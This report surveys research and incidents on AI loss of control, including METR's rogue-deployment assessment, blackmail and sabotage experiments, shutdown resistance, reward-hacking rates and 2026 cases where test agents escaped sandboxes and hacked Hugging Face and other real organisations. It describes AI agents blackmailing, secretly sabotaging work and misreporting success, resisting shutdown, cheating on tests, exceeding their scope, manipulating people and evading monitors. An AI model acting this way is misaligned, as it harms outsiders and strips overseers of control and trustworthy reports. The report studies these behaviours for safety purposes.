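Tests can overstate what an agent would achieve in the real world. A test network has to contain at least one way in, but a real network may not have one. Often nobody is monitoring the test network, no supplier cancels a suspicious account, and a failed attempt has no consequences. A 50% success rate is impressive on a software task but poor for a secret operation in which one mistake could alert the defenders.

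Weak set-ups can also make tests underestimate what agents can do. When METR ran the same tasks with two sets of testing software, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with one and 78 with the other. In the replication experiment, the Qwen3.5-122B agent gained full control of the server in 64% of runs but had to hand over to a second agent, which often failed to find the model files. Someone who wanted the attack to work would try to fix that handover.

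Evaluators also have little time. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its capability tests and used five tasks. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. On very precisely specified software projects, agents have done work that would take a person weeks or months, well beyond their measured time horizons.

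These errors affect different abilities, so they don't simply cancel out. The tests more likely understate technical skills such as hacking, where better tools and more attempts help a lot, and overstate how long an agent could survive undetected, which depends on defenders and everyday obstacles that the tests leave out.

### Means, motive and opportunity inside the developers

One assessment, by METR, did take real defences into account. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Internal use matters because staff may work with a new model for months before anyone outside the company sees it, often with access to valuable systems and large amounts of computing power. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' private reasoning, and information about how it used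 and monitored them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether these agents could secretly start a rogue deployment. It divides the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed).

The best agents completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a person 10 to 20 hours. They could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for, run more agents on it, and hide this from casual oversight.

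In METR's account, agents often cheated on very hard tasks, and an agent trained to finish a task by almost any means could take extra computing power just to finish it. Measuring how often agents make such choices requires behavioural tests.

Agents had the opportunity to do harm mainly because many employees let them use the employees' permissions without approving each step. David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude and found weaknesses in the company's monitoring, some of which it quickly fixed. He still expected a misaligned model that kept taking harmful actions to be caught within days, or weeks at most. Anthropic and OpenAI also required two people to approve access to model weights, so an agent couldn't take them with one employee's permissions alone.

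METR concluded that agents at the time "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but that the agents couldn't make them highly robust. A robust deployment would have to survive an investigation, so the agents would need to keep their access, spread to other machines, and make sure that cloud records, bills and command histories were all consistent with each other. Even an agent that got each step right 98% of the time would have only a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without an error.

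In practice, the agents were much less careful than that. Their attempts to disguise commands made the commands more conspicuous, and they gave incoherent excuses. Rein also wrote down 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that wouldn't, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which were which. The shop and the money-making test showed the same weakness. Agents do well when they can try something and learn from the result, but a hidden agent can't experiment to find out what will get it caught.

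The assessment is METR's judgement, based on tests and company information, and nobody let an agent start a real rogue deployment. Companies could redact information or withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions, because it depends on good relations with the companies. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and they gave METR more access than outside evaluators had been given before.

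In November 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues published a more mathematical version of the same approach in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a model scoring near zero on one factor gets a low combined score however high it scores on the others. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models completed a harmful task undetected in simulations.

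That is a strong correlation, but Huang and colleagues designed the simulations around the same three factors, so some agreement was likely. Across individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. The models were also fairly old by November, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the most advanced.

### What has changed since February 2026

In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the combination of abilities needed for loss of control. This is compatible with METR's finding, because an agent that secretly runs a few copies of itself for a week is a rogue deployment, but people haven't lost control if they can find and switch off the copies.

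Some of the details behind that judgement are now out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. In the month their report came out, Opus 4.6 reached its 12-hour horizon, though METR's measure requires only 50% success, which is a looser standard than "reliably". Three months later, Air and colleagues demonstrated hacking and replication in one continuous sequence. The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that an agent can get out of a sandbox and into a real network.

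The judgement has held up best on lasting control, since none of these tests shows an agent keeping itself running for weeks while a competent team tries to remove it. However, the clearest evidence that agents would fail at this comes from models of February and March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The protection also depends on agents being bad at long-term planning and judgement, abilities that developers are trying hard to improve because customers want them.

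## Experiments on what AI agents choose to do

An agent that could start a rogue deployment may never try to. To find out how agents behave when they have the chance, researchers write a fictional scenario that gives the agent a goal, an obstacle and a harmful way round it, without telling it to do harm. They run the scenario many times and count the harmful actions, then change one element, such as a threat to the agent, and repeat the runs. If the count changes, that element probably influenced the behaviour.

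### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published the best-known experiments of this kind. In one, a model handled email for a fictional company and had the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Many of the models tested threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown.

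Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models behaved normally in a control version, where they faced no threat and their goals didn't conflict with the company's.

These rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary office work, because the designers had left the models few other ways to reach their goal. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time, according to its report, as quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

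But the models didn't simply misunderstand the situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the written reasoning of a model that called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because a shutdown would end its work for American interests. The model treated survival as a step towards the goal people had given it, as Hinton's argument predicts.

### How Anthropic trained the blackmail away

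Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored 0% on the same test, according to the personal blog ice-ice-bear (2026). Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, traced the old behaviour to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. When given an agent's job, the model apparently treated the scene as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude.

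The team then gave Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of choosing the harmful option across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training in the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in scenes much like the tests | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
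| A larger set of examples with reasons | about 1% |
| Examples of advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging because the training examples were quite unlike the tests. In the examples, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. A model that improves in situations its training didn't resemble is more likely to have learned something general. Training on these examples also took about one twenty-eighth as much text as training on the larger set above.

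Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate got close to zero after Anthropic trained it on scenes similar to the test, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5, the first model in the run of 0% scores, had the same kind of training. The 0% scores from Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence, because Anthropic didn't train those models on such scenes. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues don't treat a 0% score as a guarantee of safety in other situations.

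### New scenes, new failures

Developers can train models against a known test, so researchers need new tests. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for situations in which newer models would misbehave. One AI model played the people and computer systems around the agent, and another read each transcript and classified what the agent had done.

In one scene, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was running experiments for a research team and objected to a planned change to another model. The project lead overruled it. Gemini then replaced a key file with zeros so that the run would appear to succeed but change nothing, and reported success. It admitted this only when the lead asked pointed questions.

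Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in eight more. Among 11 other models, only the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 did anything secretly, and it did so once. Open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team. Open interference is much easier to correct than secret sabotage, though the agent is still overriding the people in charge.

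Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs but are too few to show how rare it is, since a model that does something in none of 20 runs could still do it up to about 16% of the time. Lynch and colleagues also refined their scenarios using particular models, so a low score may mean only that they didn't find a version that would have produced the behaviour. They warn against using the results to rank models.

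In another of their experiments, models had to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The labelling models learned that a "non-compliant" label would help train future models not to refuse, and Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. A stricter definition cut that to 6.7%, although the model then mostly declined to give a label at all.

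In a longer version of the task, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs. When the researchers reversed the consequences, so that a "compliant" label would count against refusing, it gave no wrong labels. Its labels evidently depended on what people would do with them. This is a problem for the whole field, since researchers often use AI models to judge the results of behavioural tests. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their judge, which did better on the labelling task than most Claude models.

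Some readers will sympathise with the causes these agents acted on, such as the welfare of AI systems or opposition to surveillance. But a good cause doesn't make an agent that secretly overrides people any easier to control.

### Refusing to be switched off

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested whether models would let people switch them off. They gave each model a series of simple problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems, for example by disabling the script. Several leading models of 2025 sometimes resisted, and one did so 97% of the time in the most extreme condition.

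Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation. The models were told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told clearly which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told OpenAI's o3 that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. Schlatter's team replied with further tests in which some models interfered with the shutdown despite instructions not to.

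The confusion probably explains much, but not all, of the behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how strong the evidence is for cases where both the request and the reasons for it are clear. It also notes that most results for twelve of the models could count against widespread resistance. Resistance by some models in a puzzle falls far short of showing that a future system would resist if doing so would cause a catastrophe.

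Whether the agent stops, though, matters more to the operator trying to shut it down than why it might not. Confusion is easier to fix than other causes because the operator can write a clearer instruction.

### Cheating, from 0.8% to 62.8%

The most current comparison between developers comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. It measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and that each model attempts every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

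| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences mean little, because the rates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

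Some of the strongest models cheat least, which suggests that cheating is not an unavoidable result of making agents capable. The gaps between models from the same company also suggest that training makes a large difference. In July 2026, AISI studied cheating by five models from OpenAI and Anthropic during hacking tests, and it also attributed the cheating largely to specific training techniques, including training meant to make models behave well. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. AISI considers its rates lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some cases.

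The comparison doesn't show which techniques worked, since the models differ in many ways at once. A good score may not carry over to other situations. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the top-scoring model in the table, was better at staying within its authorised scope than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

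UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), however, reports a simulated hacking test in which Astra was more likely than Sol to attack targets it had no permission to touch, including by tampering with software that others rely on. The institute switched off the misuse classifiers for the test. A model can therefore improve at everyday programming and get worse where the damage could be much greater.

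Teammates can also change an agent's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and hypotheses fixed in advance. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

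Even after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how a large team of agents will behave, at least if they can read each other's work.

### Whether films about evil AI make AI evil

AI models learn from text that includes many stories about machines that turn on people. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the original source of Claude's blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Vermes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, asked why a company whose stated aim is to avoid such problems should blame humanity's writing instead of taking responsibility.

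*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that training on text about AI behaviour affects how models behave. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the amount of this text in the training data. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

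Kutasov and colleagues found that good examples helped a much more advanced model too. They had AI write stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Few of the stories resembled the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The stories, combined with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. It isn't clear which feature of the stories helped. Their characters had good "mental health", setting boundaries and staying calm, but any stories about kind AI might have worked just as well.

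So the text about AI that models are trained on affects how they behave. That doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail in Opus 4, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Anthropic also conceded that its later training, which it fully controlled, hadn't improved the behaviour. Developers don't need to keep stories such as *The Terminator* out of the training data, because adding better examples seems to work. A model trained without any text about dangerous AI would also be less useful to people trying to prevent it.

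### The lesson of the chimpanzees

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of misaligned goals, risks repeating three mistakes from 1970s research on ape language. The ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied on striking anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They taught sign language to chimpanzees and reported remarkable conversations, but Herbert Terrace, who led one of the projects, later studied the recordings and concluded that his chimpanzee, Nim, had mostly been copying its teachers.

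The blackmail test is open to all three complaints. The message to Kyle makes a memorable story, and words like "blackmail" suggest a human motive. It is also unclear whether the result reflects a wish to survive, loyalty to a goal, or skill at continuing a thriller. The critics work at AISI, which runs its own behavioural tests, and they want to improve such experiments.

Some later work meets part of this standard. Vaid used controls and a plan fixed in advance. Lynch and colleagues published their transcripts, reported how often each behaviour occurred, and treated the models' written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what drove the models' behaviour. They still began by searching for dramatic failures. This is a reasonable way to learn whether a failure is possible, but it can't establish how often the failure would happen in real use.

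Researchers can also defend these tests without attributing human motives to the models. AISI doesn't think cheating means that a model intends to deceive as a person would, but a cheating model can still spoil a test or delete a colleague's file. After Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests in 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins to lax security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier safety reports, so the earlier tests had identified real weaknesses, even if they hadn't predicted when those weaknesses would do damage.

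### When the model recognises the test

A model that detects that it is being tested could behave better than it would in real use, which would make the results too reassuring. It could also treat the scenario as fiction and act out a villain's role, and the results would then be too alarming. Researchers can't simply adjust the score without knowing which effect is stronger.

In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of runs where it stated in its reasoning that the scene was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that the scene was a test. This suggests that suspecting a test can make a model look much safer, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which belief the model stated.

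In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scene, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. With so few runs, that difference is too small to be meaningful. But the model that most often suspected a test also committed sabotage most often, so Lynch and colleagues can't rule out a connection. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise one.

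Test awareness is likely to become a bigger problem for old tests, since newer models may have read about them. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models whose pre-training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models couldn't have known about it, but later models might. Tests built from real work, such as OpenAI's programming tasks, should be harder to recognise, though OpenAI still lists test awareness as a limitation of its results.

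A model that misbehaved only in apparent tests would still be unsafe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, Claude was actually on the open internet, and it broke into the systems of real organisations.

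## Incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems unasked

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests. Nobody had asked the agents to, which makes these the clearest known cases of autonomous harmful action outside a staged scenario. Nearly all of them began as hacking tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve secret data called a flag.

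### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case began on 7 July, when OpenAI started a big round of ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, and according to the instructions, only a solution using that flaw would pass. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. It ran them without many of the safeguards on its public models, to measure what the models could do.

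Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left their test environment, reached the internet and contacted one another. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

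OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were in contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a figure OpenAI called accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

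On 9 July the agents took control of a system run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and later used it as a base. The next day one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed online. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by the following morning they had spread through much of its infrastructure. They obtained some private data and credentials for further systems, including the company's messaging platform. From 13 July agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of one group of machines.

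The agents gained nothing from all this. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking the scoring program or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Willison's explanation soon after the break-in, that the model was trying to steal the answers, was therefore incomplete.

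### "We should continue"

Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack took part. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts very rarely changed what an agent did.

A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued the attack but avoided deleting or restarting servers. A third asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when one objected. None of the agents alerted a person, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

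The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, which the first took as permission. OpenAI had trained some of its models to work in teams, and it thinks the unauthorised contact may have begun with this training. Vaid's experiments had found that teammates similarly influenced cheating.

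Training may also have encouraged the cheating. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that the agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. The training had rewarded some of this behavior.

### How people noticed, and the damage

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack three days later without knowing whose model was responsible. The attack had already slowed before the lockout. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them.

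OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. An internal team had already seen agents reach the internet in late May, during training. A security team closed some gaps in early July, but the people in charge of that response didn't know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI normally has software check its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't used it on the hacking tests. The company later found that the current version of this software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

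According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, but it found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did copy some private test data to a public location. The safeguards of commercial models also slowed Hugging Face's investigation.

The evidence about the agents' reasoning is unusually detailed but not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues had six days to review about 1,300 records, many of them very large, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they say the text marks any redactions important to their conclusions.

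### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. An outside company, Irregular, built the tests. Claude's instructions ruled out an internet connection, but one was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models behaved quite differently from one another.

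- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took login details and got into a database of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get into that company's database.
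- An unreleased research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require one. Early in the run it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

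These incidents came to light only when Anthropic searched for them. The earliest of these runs dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that the first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. Its later assessment adds that, in the Opus 4.7 case, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

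### The UK AI Security Institute's case

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the misuse classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

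In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI tools to run malicious code. AISI had never seen a model under test try to manipulate real people in this way.

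AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. They found no resulting harm, but in several cases an alert person was almost the only thing that kept the agent from succeeding.

Errors in the setup contributed. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. This resembles the ExploitGym case, where agents with apparently impossible tasks did most of the cheating. But in other runs, the agent went beyond the task even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that safety-trained models needed this instruction.

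### Meta, Google and several governments

The Associated Press lists similar cases in *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026). Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had reached the internet during a hacking test and broken into another company. Irregular, which also ran this test, traced the episode to the problem Anthropic had already disclosed. In September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public place in the other two.

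Irregular also ran the Google tests. Incidents at three developers therefore aren't independent evidence of a problem, and much of the pattern may come from how one supplier ran its tests. The OpenAI and AISI cases did not involve Irregular, as far as their reports show.

Other agents got into government websites or tried to. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal. The portal held no personal information, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach. Transluce, a research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. It also found failed attempts to hack Canada's national library and archives, though it wasn't confident that OpenAI's agents were behind them.

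A later version of the timeline on ABC News (2026) includes one case that did not involve hacking. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up in spam and never reached detectives. The damage was trivial, but the case shows that an agent can involve outsiders without being told to attack anything.

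| Case | Safeguards reduced | Internet access intended | Reason to know the target was real | Aim | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes, and many noted that it was out of scope | Better test scores | Break-in, with some private data and credentials taken |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | Yes | No | Yes, and it recognised this in all four runs | The flag | User data taken, records deleted |
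| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Yes | No | Yes, but it explained the signs away | The flag | Malicious code on 15 systems, one company's database entered |
| Anthropic's research model | Yes | No | Yes, and it stopped once it accepted this | The flag | One company's application broken into |
| AISI's agents, mainly Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but what they understood is unclear | Solving the challenge | None known |
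| Meta's model | Unclear | No | Unclear | Passing a hacking test | Another company broken into |

### Six in 141,006 and ten in 122

Anthropic's first search found harmful behaviour in about one run in 23,500, and AISI found it in about one in 12. The two rates measure different things, so they cannot be used to compare how dangerous the agents were.

Most importantly, the agents had different opportunities to attack real systems. AISI gave internet access to every agent in its 122 runs and set them a very hard challenge. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were all those in which Claude might have got onto the internet, but in most of them it presumably couldn't, and so had no way to attack a real company. The share of runs with an open connection that ended in an attack would be a more useful figure, but Anthropic didn't include the number of runs with an open connection in its July report.

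Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into someone's systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts and messages to strangers. AISI's total would be much lower by Anthropic's standard. Anthropic relied on an automated search, which missed at least one case, whereas AISI had experts help review far fewer runs.

Neither set of runs is a random sample. Four of Anthropic's six came from one test with an unlucky choice of company name. In AISI's test, some agents used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind, so one bad run made others more likely.

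Comparing models within AISI's test is fairer, because they worked under similar conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine bad runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35, or 3%, and the other five models had none in 44 runs. Mythos 5 was evidently more likely to do this than the others, though some of them may have been less able to.

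### Whether the agents knew

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. Its view was roughly that the fault lay mainly with the people who connected Claude to the internet, if Claude honestly believed that everything it attacked was part of a game. Anthropic had relied on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude regularly described the real internet as a simulation.

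A few weeks later Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original runs with altered evidence. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it wasn't in a simulation, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of the original evidence, without the rest of the run, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Having a task to finish seems to have made the model worse at judging whether it was in a simulation.

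Using the same method, the researchers found that Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when they added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clear statement of the limits might well have prevented that case. The research model kept going in most of the replays, so its original decision to stop, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign, may have been luck.

Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case to test newer models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test doesn't show how they would behave on the real internet.

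In October, AISI published its own replays of the original test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which used a simulation of the test and also asked the models direct questions about it. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

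These replays make ignorance a much weaker excuse, because the models could apparently recognise the harm when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that testers should take an attack seriously even if the model says it thinks it is in a simulation. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

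According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in the replays because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested. Only an improvement due to training is likely to carry over to real systems.

### Whether these were failures of test security

Ortutay reports that many critics of the industry blame the companies' lax security. The critics have a strong case, because developers had switched off safeguards, left open connections they thought were closed, and failed to watch tests as they ran. Anthropic believes that the isolation it had intended would have prevented all of its incidents, and that the misuse classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three main ones. OpenAI found that a model was more than 100 times less likely to attack its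 research systems when run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

The agents had orders to hack something, often with no solution available within the rules. Customers' agents rarely work under such conditions, which is a reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary chatbot. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. However, the Philadelphia tip came from an ordinary task on the web, which is a small reason not to rely too much on these reassurances.

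But poor security explains only why the agents could do harm, not why they did it, so their behavior is a problem too. In AISI's test, models with the same internet access behaved very differently. At Hugging Face, a few agents refused to join an attack that hundreds of others were carrying out. OpenAI's agents also actively overcame the barriers around them, while Anthropic's used access that had been left open.

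AISI (2026) sees a problem in both the test environment and the model's behaviour. It wants test environments that prevent harm even if a model misbehaves, and it investigates the behaviour separately because people increasingly give agents long tasks without supervision. Fixing only the tests would leave the behaviour for someone else to discover, perhaps at a company that never expected its agent to attack anyone.

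### What "rogue" suggests

Reporters quickly settled on the word "rogue" for these incidents. Cameron (2026) used it in the title of a Scientific American article, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, and wrote that the agent "ran amok". Ortutay's timeline has the heading "Meta's Muse goes rogue" above an item that mostly describes a configuration mistake.

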